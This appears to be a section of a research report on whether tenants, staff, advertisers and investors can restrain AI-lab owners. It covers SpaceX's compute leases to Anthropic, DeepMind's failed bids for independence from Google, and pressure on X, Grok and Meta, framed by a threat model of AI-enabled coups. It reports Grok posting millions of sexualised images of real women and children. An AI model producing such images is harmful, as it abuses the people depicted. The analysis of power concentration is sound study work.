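Musk's company and Anthropic made their first agreements in May 2026, three months after Musk called Anthropic "evil". According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Musk had unused computers ahead of the stock market listing, and Anthropic was severely short of computers.

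Under these agreements, Anthropic could use about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus and Colossus II. It would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. After the first three months, either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, so agreements that appeared to be worth about $45 billion over three years could end after six months.

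Musk described the terms slightly differently in a post quoted by Gizmodo, calling the deal a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. Read literally, that means the deal could end after about nine months at the earliest, but his 180 days may include both the three fixed months and the notice period. He also wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to Parameter, he told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the computers back if computing became very scarce, and promised a "reasonable off-ramp".

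At the full original rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about half of the AI division's revenue of $7.56 billion. As Customer B, it actually paid about $5.03 billion, which is 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue of $14.58 billion. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reported the percentage. If all of that money was for computing, Anthropic provided two thirds of the AI division's revenue.

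The companies had enlarged the deal in the meantime. Anthropic would spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, according to its prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The monthly payment would rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google could end the agreement if SpaceX did not provide the promised Nvidia chips by the end of September. Google has its own chips, but it evidently wanted more computing power than it could build in time. It depends on SpaceX much less than Anthropic does, since these payments equal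 only about 5% of Alphabet's recent capital expenditure.

The next table shows how quickly SpaceX has come to rely on Anthropic. The second-quarter figures are based on The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, which gave Customer B's share as 19.5% and also took Customer B to be Anthropic. The last row is a projection that assumes Anthropic and Google both pay their full rates, Google paid nothing before October, and all other revenue stays at its third-quarter level.

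| Period | Anthropic's payments | Share of AI revenue | Share of all SpaceX revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.5 billion | 59% | 19.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $5.0 billion | 67% | 34.5% |
| A quarter at full rates | $9.3 billion | 64% | 43% |

Musk's own AI products bring in little by comparison. The AI division, which includes X as well as Grok, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, before the large rental deals began. If its own products earned about the same in the third quarter, they provided only 11% of the division's revenue. The rest came mainly from renting computers to Anthropic and other labs, including Reflection AI, a smaller developer. The company that trains Grok would therefore suffer little damage if people stopped paying for it.

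### How binding the rental contracts are

These contracts are less secure than their large totals suggest. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX counted only the revenue from periods that neither side could cancel. *The Capital Recovery Clock* (Perera, 2026) puts that revenue at $14.1 billion, including money the company had already earned. The original Anthropic and Google deals would have been worth about $75 billion at full rates, so less than a fifth was firm. The AI division spent more than $14.1 billion on data centres and equipment in that quarter alone.

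Anthropic can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 under one of its two current contracts with SpaceX and from March 2027 under the other, Infobae reported. After that, its firm commitment will be about three months' rent, or $9.3 billion, however large the total through 2029. This gives Anthropic power over SpaceX, which would lose about $37 billion a year if Anthropic left and whose operations already fall far short of paying for its data centres.

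SpaceX might find other tenants. Musk told investors in October that the company rents out computing at roughly the current market price, according to finanzen.at's *Anleger der SpaceX-Aktie beunruhigt* (2026). If computing is still scarce when Anthropic leaves, another lab may take the space at a similar rent, but in a glut SpaceX could be left with idle machines or have to accept much lower rent. Anthropic's power over SpaceX therefore grows with the number of other places it can rent computing, as Emerson's theory would predict.

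The shortage that protects SpaceX from losing a tenant also makes its threat to evict one more serious. Anthropic also rents from larger cloud companies and from smaller specialists such as Nscale and Lambda, but it would struggle to replace hundreds of thousands of chips in 90 days if every other data centre were full.

### What happens if a tenant leaves

Soon after the deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computers if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". This is very close to how a supplier would behave if the deterrent argument were right, except that this supplier owns a competing lab. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the post, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and saw a new risk to Anthropic's supply.

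Fortune (2026) reported that the right was not in the companies' formal announcement and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. SpaceX hardly needed it, because the original terms let it end the arrangement for any reason after the first three months, with notice. A separate right would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act immediately. SpaceX also runs the buildings, so it could breach the contract by cutting Anthropic off and argue about compensation later.

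Anthropic has less power to restrain Musk than its share of SpaceX's revenue suggests, because leaving would free hundreds of thousands of GPUs for xAI. Meta gets no such benefit when an advertiser leaves. SpaceX told investors it was an advantage that the contracts allowed it to move capacity to its own projects if needed.

If Anthropic stopped renting SpaceX's chips, Musk's lab would have more computing power in the short run. But the lost rent would make it harder for SpaceX to build more data centres, so Anthropic's departure could still stop a plan that needed years of growth. If Anthropic's leaders came to suspect a power grab, they might do better to keep using the chips and warn the authorities, though SpaceX could respond by giving notice to end the contract.

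Musk could also get ahead of a rival by taking back the computers it rents from SpaceX. If the company took back the original 325,000 GPUs from Anthropic and gave them to xAI, the difference between the two labs would change by 650,000 GPUs, because Anthropic would lose as many as xAI gained. An owner who rents computers to competitors therefore has an unusual way to get the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warned about. SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month in rent if it evicted Anthropic completely. Its savings, about $90 billion at the end of September, could replace that rent for 29 months if it spent the money on nothing else.

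An ordinary business would be foolish to give up so much income unless its own models could earn more with the same chips. Anthropic can therefore expect to remain a tenant for as long as Musk wants the rent more than the computing power, though someone about to try to seize power would probably want the computing power more.

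## Case history: DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control, 2014 to 2026

DeepMind's founders sold their London start-up to Google in 2014, then spent about seven years trying to limit what Google could do with it. They tried contract terms, an ethics board, a new legal structure and a threat to leave, but none of these gave them a lasting power to refuse Google. They had little to bargain with because Google both owned DeepMind and supplied its computing capacity. Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from SpaceX, can look for another supplier if SpaceX cuts it off.

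Most of the evidence comes from people who took part. The main account of the negotiations is Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to CFR, the American think tank where Mallaby is a fellow, the book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who led DeepMind until August 2026. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June 2026, describes a later fight over military work. Hassabis and Turner both lost the arguments they describe, and Google has published little about its own reasons. This is also a single case, and a lab that earned more money, or whose owner needed the lab more, might have reached a different settlement.

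### Promises made at the sale

Google paid an estimated $650 million for DeepMind, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build AI with general human abilities, which would cost far more than a start-up could easily raise. Axios, citing Mallaby, reported that Hassabis understood when he sold that whoever could afford to keep competing would win the race.

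He attached conditions to the sale. By his account, the agreement barred military or intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, as Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) recounts. Google also promised an ethics board.

Usually only the people who signed a contract can enforce it. The sellers had become Google employees, so they would have had to sue the company that paid them and funded their research. The condition on military use also became harder to apply in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Researchers from both groups then built the Gemini models, and it was hard to tell which parts came from DeepMind.

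The ethics board failed sooner. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX in 2015, but it never became a working check. By December of that year, Musk had helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. Few outsiders knew enough about advanced AI to judge DeepMind's work, and some of those who did had the money or skill to start their own labs, so Google had good reason to hesitate before showing them its plans.

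### A board on which Google could be outvoted

The founders then asked for a board with real authority over the lab. Mallaby describes a plan for nine members, with three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either side would need two independents to win, so Alphabet could have lost a vote about a lab it owned and funded. Much would have depended on who chose the independent members and who could dismiss them.

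Under a related plan, DeepMind would have become a "global interest company", meant to serve the world and not only Alphabet's shareholders. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control powerful AI. *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*, Analytics India Magazine's summary of the Journal's report, noted that Google had concentrated on making money from DeepMind's research since buying the company.

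Google had obvious reasons to refuse. DeepMind's founders wanted it to keep paying for the research but give up final authority over how the research was used. Alphabet's directors would have had to explain to shareholders why they had given away control of a valuable business.

Independence might not have made a power grab less likely, either. The nine-member board would have weakened Alphabet's power to dismiss Hassabis or take away his chips, so the public would have had to rely on the six members from outside DeepMind to watch him. Such a board protects much better against a dangerous owner than against a dangerous lab leader who has won over two of the independent members.

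### The $5 billion threat

According to Mallaby, the founders sought $5 billion in pledges from outside investors so that they could credibly threaten to leave Google. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion. In Emerson's terms, the founders were trying to reduce their dependence on Google by finding another source of funding.

The sum was large for a research lab at the time. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million on revenue of £266 million from other Alphabet companies. Its costs were therefore about £743 million, or roughly $950 million. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted a little over five years.

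But the money would have paid for a new lab. The founders could not have taken DeepMind's code, patents or computers with them because Alphabet owned them, a point central to the economists' theory of asset ownership. They would have had to persuade researchers to give up Google's pay and chips for a company that did not yet exist. The new lab would also have needed more computing power every year, and would soon have had to ask for more money from investors, who might have wanted a say in how it was run.

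If the founders had left, Google would have been hurt by losing them and probably many of their colleagues. But it would still have owned everything they had made, and it had a second AI research group, Google Brain. Google could let the talks drag on, while leaving became more expensive for the founders as AI models grew. OpenAI's staff were in a much stronger position when they threatened to leave in 2023, because Microsoft had offered to hire them and already had the computers they needed.

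Google refused the plan, and in 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over. The Journal reported that a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. These executives might well have stopped a careless project, but they were a poor safeguard against Google's own leaders, who could promote or dismiss them.

The 2023 merger followed the same pattern. Google DeepMind (2023) announced a Scientific Board to oversee the new unit's research progress and direction. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher, would lead it, and its other members would come from the groups Google was combining.

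### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis eventually concluded that he had been pursuing the wrong kind of safeguard. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted a "trustless" arrangement, which would work even if the people involved did not trust each other. He later worked on building trust with Google's leaders so that he would have a say when a safety question came up. He said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

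This argument has some merit. DeepMind's first ethics board achieved nothing, and OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. An executive whom the chief executive trusts may also hear about a bad idea early, when it is still easy to drop. Outsiders would not know how often that had happened, so the public record probably understates Hassabis's influence.

Turner objects that someone with a say in the company's decisions faces the same pressure in a conflict as a board member, and has stronger reasons to give way. Hassabis had colleagues he liked, shares in the company and a lab that he had spent his career building. He also could not outvote anyone. If he had disagreed with Pichai about something important, he could have argued, resigned or gone along with Pichai's decision.

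### The Pentagon agreement

The ban on military work was the clearest test of what influence from inside Google could protect. In 2018 Google dropped a military contract after its employees protested, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind and its founders also pledged that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In February 2025 Google removed both bans from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, and later said that the principles had not changed.

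Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. Turner wanted Google to refuse too but decided a mass protest would not work. He guessed that Pichai would hardly notice the loss of 100 ordinary engineers but would listen to one person the company could not replace. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed the 2018 pledge.

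About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to fight for them. In March Dean joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in signing a legal brief that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The New York Times then reported that the signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had already backed out once. But the Pentagon wanted fewer limits, so it would probably respond by preferring a more compliant supplier.

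Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a seven-member review body. Google's cloud division, which sells to governments, would have had two seats. The body could have delayed a contract by up to ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but a yearly report would have disclosed this to all of the company's AI staff. Turner expected this to add friction to bad contracts but did not claim that it would prevent them.

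The proposal depended on Dean, the chief scientist, who would have appointed the members. He did not take up the idea when he and Turner had lunch in March. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. They referred Turner to their subordinates and never sent an assessment. Dean left less than five months after the lunch, so even if Google had adopted the plan, the company's leaders would have chosen the next chief scientist.

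In late April about 600 employees, including some senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reject classified work. The company had almost 195,000 employees, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* (2026). Google signed the agreement anyway. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 at night, and says the company never announced the agreement internally.

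The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It includes language against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* (2026) reported that it gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* (2026) described the language as a restriction. Turner considers the language unenforceable because it states what the parties intend and what should not happen. On a classified network, Google might not learn that anyone had ignored that language.

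Google's spokesperson said in May that the company still believed AI should not be used for those two purposes without proper safeguards, and later said it had been receptive to Turner's ideas. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (2026) reported that Google reviews government contracts against its AI principles. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so internal review can lead the company to turn down business.

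The agreement suggests that a promise like the one from 2014 gives little protection once the owner has a strong reason to break it. Nobody outside Google had standing to enforce the promise, and the insiders who had asked for it did not stop the agreement. Hassabis may have won concessions that nobody has reported, though Turner doubts it because he thinks the terms were close to the weakest imaginable. The agreement is not evidence that anyone at Google would help with a coup, since selling AI to an elected government is lawful and many people think American companies should do it.

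### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Pichai and Hassabis's memos in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Pichai presented the move as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on the future of advanced AI, and Hassabis wrote that the decision was his own.

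Three engineers on his staff disagreed. They told Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) that the lab was losing independence because nobody had inherited the title of chief executive. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. Google disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London.

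Both descriptions can be accurate. A lab may choose its own experiments and still have no power to refuse its parent, which is the power DeepMind's founders had been asking for. The autonomy Google allows lasts as long as Pichai, or Google's founders, whose votes control Alphabet, find it useful.

The change also affects who could obstruct an improper order from Larry Page or Sergey Brin. Kavukcuoglu, who has been at DeepMind for 13 years and works at Google's California headquarters, has replaced Hassabis as the last person such an order would normally pass through. He could also refuse it, but Google could replace him more quietly because he is less famous. Hassabis has a Nobel Prize and a public reputation, so dismissing him over a matter of principle would have embarrassed Google.

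Brin may not need to go through Pichai or Kavukcuoglu. One engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" with Gemini and that Hassabis was rarely seen in that part of the office. Turner, a former employee who ranked far below Brin and Page, guessed in a comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Brin supported the Pentagon agreement and that Page was no longer paying attention. If he is right, the two founders' need to agree is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because Page is not watching what Brin does.

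Hassabis has meanwhile proposed a check from outside the company, an American standards body that would oversee the leading labs. It would be modelled on FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers (*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, 2026).

### Whether staff who can leave are a check

Google's researchers are a more promising check on the company than many outside investors, because Google needs them and they can resign at any time. Several well-known people left in 2026.

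| Person | Work at Google | Resigned or left | Reason given, or next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | Co-leader of Gemini | June | Joined OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Nobel laureate, co-inventor of AlphaFold | June | Joined Anthropic |
| Alex Turner | AI safety researcher | June | Pentagon agreement |
| René Mayrhofer | Director, Android security | June | Pentagon agreement |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist | August | Started a company |
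| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist | October | Oversight of military AI |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer | October | Military contracts |

The people Google would have found hardest to replace left for other jobs, while those who left in protest had less power to hurt it. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Employees told Nolan that many people left because of rivals' offers, frustration at falling behind and the hope of getting rich from a stock market listing.

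Dean's case is harder to classify. Turner praised him for leaving, since Dean's 2018 pledge seemed to require it, but also noted that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. Google will be a founding investor in Dean's company and supply it with cloud computing. Three other prominent researchers left with him, including Oriol Vinyals, a technical leader of Gemini. Google could lose some of its best people and still own part of what they do next, as it does when they join Anthropic, in which it has a large stake.

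A resignation can restrain an owner only if the owner expects it and can prevent it by behaving better. A researcher who leaves for more money gives the owner a reason to raise pay. One engineer said Google responded to the departures with large retention bonuses. Those bonuses would also make it more expensive for the remaining staff to resign on grounds of conscience.

Turner had foreseen a related difficulty with group threats. If several senior people vowed to leave together, Pichai would only have to win over a few of them, perhaps with $15 million each, and the rest would lose confidence. Suppose that a threat needs five people and each has an 80% chance of holding firm, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is

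0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

This is why he wanted a single indispensable person. The weakness of relying on one person is that everything depends on that person's courage. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. But Dean may have made the threat without success, and he has not given his own account.

Liguori, by contrast, later said that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (2026). Unlike people who resign, strikers keep their jobs and the influence to make demands. After the Pentagon agreement, she had stopped work for a time by using sick leave and holiday, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She told the BBC that her fellow employees were afraid to speak openly. Google replied that it had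 safe channels for complaints and prohibited retaliation.

All these protests concerned contracts that staff could read about in the newspapers, but Turner learned of the Pentagon agreement only after Google had signed it. A plan to seize power would be far better hidden, and staff could refuse to help only if one of them recognised it and told the others in time.

A union might make it easier for DeepMind's staff to act together. London staff began a campaign for one in May, and Google declined to recognise it voluntarily. On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The company would have to respect the ballot's result. Estimates of how many people would qualify are about 1,000 (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and 1,200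 (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

The organisers want a contractual right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That would be the first binding limit on Google that anyone at DeepMind had won since the sale, and a union could enforce it without relying on a founder or a famous scientist. But it would protect only the person who refuses, and Google could give the work to its staff in California, whom the London union would not represent.

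## Case histories: when advertisers, shareholders and business partners pushed back

Google's researchers mostly threatened to withhold their work, and Google signed the Pentagon agreement anyway. Advertisers on X, formerly Twitter, went further and helped cut its advertising revenue by more than half, but Elon Musk still ran it much as he pleased. He did restrict Grok in January 2026 after it produced millions of sexualised images, but most of the visible pressure came from governments. Of the owners, Mark Zuckerberg conceded the most to investors. He cut Meta's staff and spending after its share price collapsed in 2022, although nobody could outvote him.

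### Advertisers leave X

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022. Some large advertisers paused their spending within weeks, fearing he would allow more abuse on the site and their brands would appear beside it. More left in November 2023, including Apple, Disney and IBM, after he endorsed an antisemitic post. He apologised for the post but answered the advertisers with an obscene insult and later sued some of them, as Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* recalled.

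Twitter's advertising revenue was $4.51 billion in 2021, the last full year before Elon Musk bought the company, according to Digital Applied (2026). X's was $1.8 billion in 2025, Social Media Today reported. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of its prospectus, reports that advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, which the company attributed to the loss of advertising partners, and rose by $116 million in 2025. Together with the 2025 total, these changes imply that X earned about $2.3 billion from advertising in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024. If revenue had stayed at its 2021 level, X would have earned about $7.8 billion more from 2023 through 2025.

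The boycott did not cause all of that loss. The advertising market was weak in late 2022, and Musk had dismissed many of the ad sales staff.

The table compares X and xAI with the SpaceX division that includes Starlink. SpaceX did not own X or xAI until February 2026, but its filing includes their results for all three years.

| Year | Advertising revenue | Other revenue of X and xAI | Operating loss of X and xAI | Operating profit of Starlink's division |
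|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $4.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $1.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $4.4 billion |

The 2023 loss was mostly an accounting charge for abandoning the Twitter name, and the 2025 loss came largely from AI research. X's advertising revenue fell by $479 million between 2023 and 2025, but its other revenue, mainly from subscriptions and selling access to data, rose by $719 million. Musk had also cut costs heavily. Even in 2024, the worst year for advertising, X and xAI together made $347 million before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring costs.

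X also attacked the advertisers' ability to act together. The World Federation of Advertisers had set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. It was the kind of alliance Emerson thought weaker parties would need. X sued in August 2024, accusing the federation and companies such as Mars and CVS Health of an illegal boycott. GARM closed two days later because it could not afford to fight the case, according to *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (Webster, 2024).

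A judge dismissed X's lawsuit against the advertisers in March 2026 (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). The judge held that X had not shown any harm that antitrust law recognises, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). But GARM, the advertisers' alliance, had shut down 19 months earlier. A rich owner with a weak legal case can still break up an alliance of customers if the alliance has little money for legal defence.

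X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, claiming that the group's reports had driven advertisers away. A court dismissed that suit too, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

Two months before the antitrust ruling, X said nearly all its top advertisers had returned (Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*). If they had, they were spending far less than before. Musk seems to have made few lasting concessions to win them back.

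### How SpaceX came to carry X's debts

Twitter's buyers had borrowed about $13 billion for the purchase, and X had to make the loan payments from its shrinking revenue. In March 2025 xAI bought X with xAI shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debts. X's owners therefore received about 29% of the merged company. xAI's earlier investors now also owned most of a social network, and the merged company owed X's debts. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had tested either price.

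In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders held a non-binding vote on whether the company, which Musk also runs, should invest in xAI. Shareholders cast more votes for the idea than against it, but abstentions kept support below half. Tesla's board still agreed in January 2026 to invest $2 billion.

A few days after Tesla announced its investment in xAI, SpaceX acquired xAI in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. The investors who had bought Twitter with Musk now probably held stakes worth more on paper than they had put in, although X's advertising revenue was still 60% lower than in 2021.

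In March SpaceX borrowed $20 billion to repay X and xAI loans, including xAI notes with an interest rate of 12.5%. SpaceX reported that the new loan's interest rate would be at most 1.75 percentage points above a standard short-term rate. If that short-term rate were 4%, SpaceX would pay at most 5.75%, less than half the rate on the xAI notes.

In return, the lenders obtained terms that protect repayment. SpaceX may not move Starlink's assets out of the group, and its debt, minus most of its cash, may not exceed 3.75 times a measure of its earnings. SpaceX also had to use the proceeds of its stock market listing to repay the loan within six months, so the investors who bought its shares in June 2026 in effect paid off X's and xAI's old lenders.

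These mergers can fairly be called rescues, though they did more to fund xAI's research than to make up for X's lost advertising. The AI division spent $5.1 billion on research and development in 2025, nearly twice the $2.7 billion drop in X's annual advertising revenue since 2021. Starlink's profits could not cover the division's losses. Axios reported that the combined group lost $4.9 billion that year. The group raised $26.4 billion from investors and lenders.

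Outsiders could therefore still have refused to invest, but they chose to put money in. One investor told ION Analytics that SpaceX was unlikely to have free cash flow for some time, if ever, and that people were buying its shares for the growth story. Investors who might have refused to fund X alone were willing to fund a company that combined it with rockets, satellites and AI.

Combining businesses can also expose the healthy ones to pressure over the conduct of the others. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's financial assets in the country over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not yet own. X gave in to the court's demands that autumn. Advertisers had no similar way to put pressure on Starlink.

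### Grok's sexualised images

Grok has a public account on X, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. The requests multiplied on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

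CCDH used a broader definition and estimated about 3 million images, including more than 23,000 of children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images, which included 101 such images of children. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number for children could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

X's users did not leave, and on 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. The same day, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. Within four weeks, Tesla had invested in xAI and SpaceX had taken it over. The Pentagon announced during the scandal that it would use Grok. Paid Grok subscriptions rose from about 0.9 million at the end of December to 1.9 million at the end of March, though the later figure includes a new "Lite" version. Some investors and customers may have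 complained privately, but this evidence shows no general withdrawal.

The table sets each known change to Grok beside the pressure that came before it.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Earlier pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | X lets only paying users create images through Grok's account | Victims' complaints, and condemnation and inquiries by governments |
| By 14 January | Grok's account on X stops undressing real people | Blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia, and a British investigation |
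| By 21 January | Grok's developer promises the Philippines to remove image manipulation | A block by the Philippines |
| Uncertain | xAI makes its separate Grok app stricter | Apple's rejection of an update and threat to remove the app |

After the first change, paying users could still produce the abusive images. Two days later, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, 2026), and Malaysia followed. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Fortune (2026) found that Grok still appeared to be producing thousands of sexualised images.

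California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, and X announced its wider ban a few hours later, according to Newser's *X Limits Grok After Backlash Over Deepfakes*. California's investigation probably didn't cause the ban, because Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026), in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests*, had already reported the change for European users at 15:43 GMT, or 7:43 a.m. in California. The Asian blocks and the British investigation are more plausible causes, and Apple may have contributed privately.

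Apple came close to removing Grok from its app store. Three senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok. They argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims, some made in court, that their app stores were safer than other ways of getting apps (*Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office). Apple therefore had both commercial and moral reasons to act.

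Apple later told senators, in a letter quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), that it had rejected an update to the Grok app in January and warned the developer that it might remove the app. Apple had found that X had largely fixed its own app but that the Grok app still broke the rules. It accepted a later version, and neither app left the store. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) concluded that Apple had instigated the changes, though governments were pressing for them at the same time.

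This is the clearest case of a business partner getting a change by threatening to withhold something Musk's lab needed. But the change was limited. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Apple may not have approved the stricter version by then, or it may have allowed some of these images.

The governments restored access to Grok after receiving promises. The Philippines announced its decision on 21 January, after the developer committed to safety fixes (Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026)). Indonesia followed on 1 February and threatened another suspension if it found violations (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)).

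Musk's companies lost little money that can be traced to the images. X's advertising revenue was $100 million lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but SpaceX attributed the drop to a rebuild of the advertising system. The AI division's legal expenses rose by $33 million, but that figure covers cases of all kinds. SpaceX also took on xAI's investigations and lawsuits, which may cost it much more later. The women and children in the pictures suffered most of the harm. In its June prospectus, SpaceX still listed a "Spicy" image mode among Grok's features and warned that the mode might draw regulators' attention.

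Governments can also force commercial partners to act when they would not do so on their own. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies, advertising services and internet providers to stop serving a platform, according to The Media Leader. Such an order avoids the problem that defeated GARM, because nobody has to organise the partners or pay for their legal defence.

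### Meta retreats in 2022

Meta's shares fell 77%, from about $382 in September 2021 to about $89 in early November 2022. Part of the fall was due to Apple, a business partner, which had made it harder to track iPhone users for advertising. Meta expected this to cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022, and that summer it reported its first ever fall in revenue. Zuckerberg was also spending heavily on the metaverse, his plan for virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Botros (2022) reported that Zuckerberg's fortune had shrunk by more than $70 billion since he renamed the company in October 2021.

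On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter, published an open letter to Zuckerberg. Altimeter owned about 0.1% of Meta (2.5 million shares, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Investor*). That was too little to outvote anyone, so Gerstner had to persuade Zuckerberg or embarrass him.

Two days later Meta forecast higher spending for 2023, and its shares fell about a quarter in a day. On 9 November Zuckerberg announced that he would lay off 11,000 people, 13% of the staff, and in March 2023 he announced another 10,000 job cuts. The next table compares Gerstner's requests, as listed in Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*, with Meta's later results.

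| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Headcount fell by 23%, from about 87,300 in September 2022 to 67,300 at the end of 2023 |
| Cut yearly capital expenditure of $30 billion by at least $5 billion | Capital expenditure fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023 |
| Limit the metaverse division to $5 billion a year | The division's operating loss rose from about $14 billion in 2022 to $16 billion in 2023 |

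Zuckerberg did most of what investors wanted on staffing and part of what they wanted on data centres, but made no concessions on the project he cared about most.

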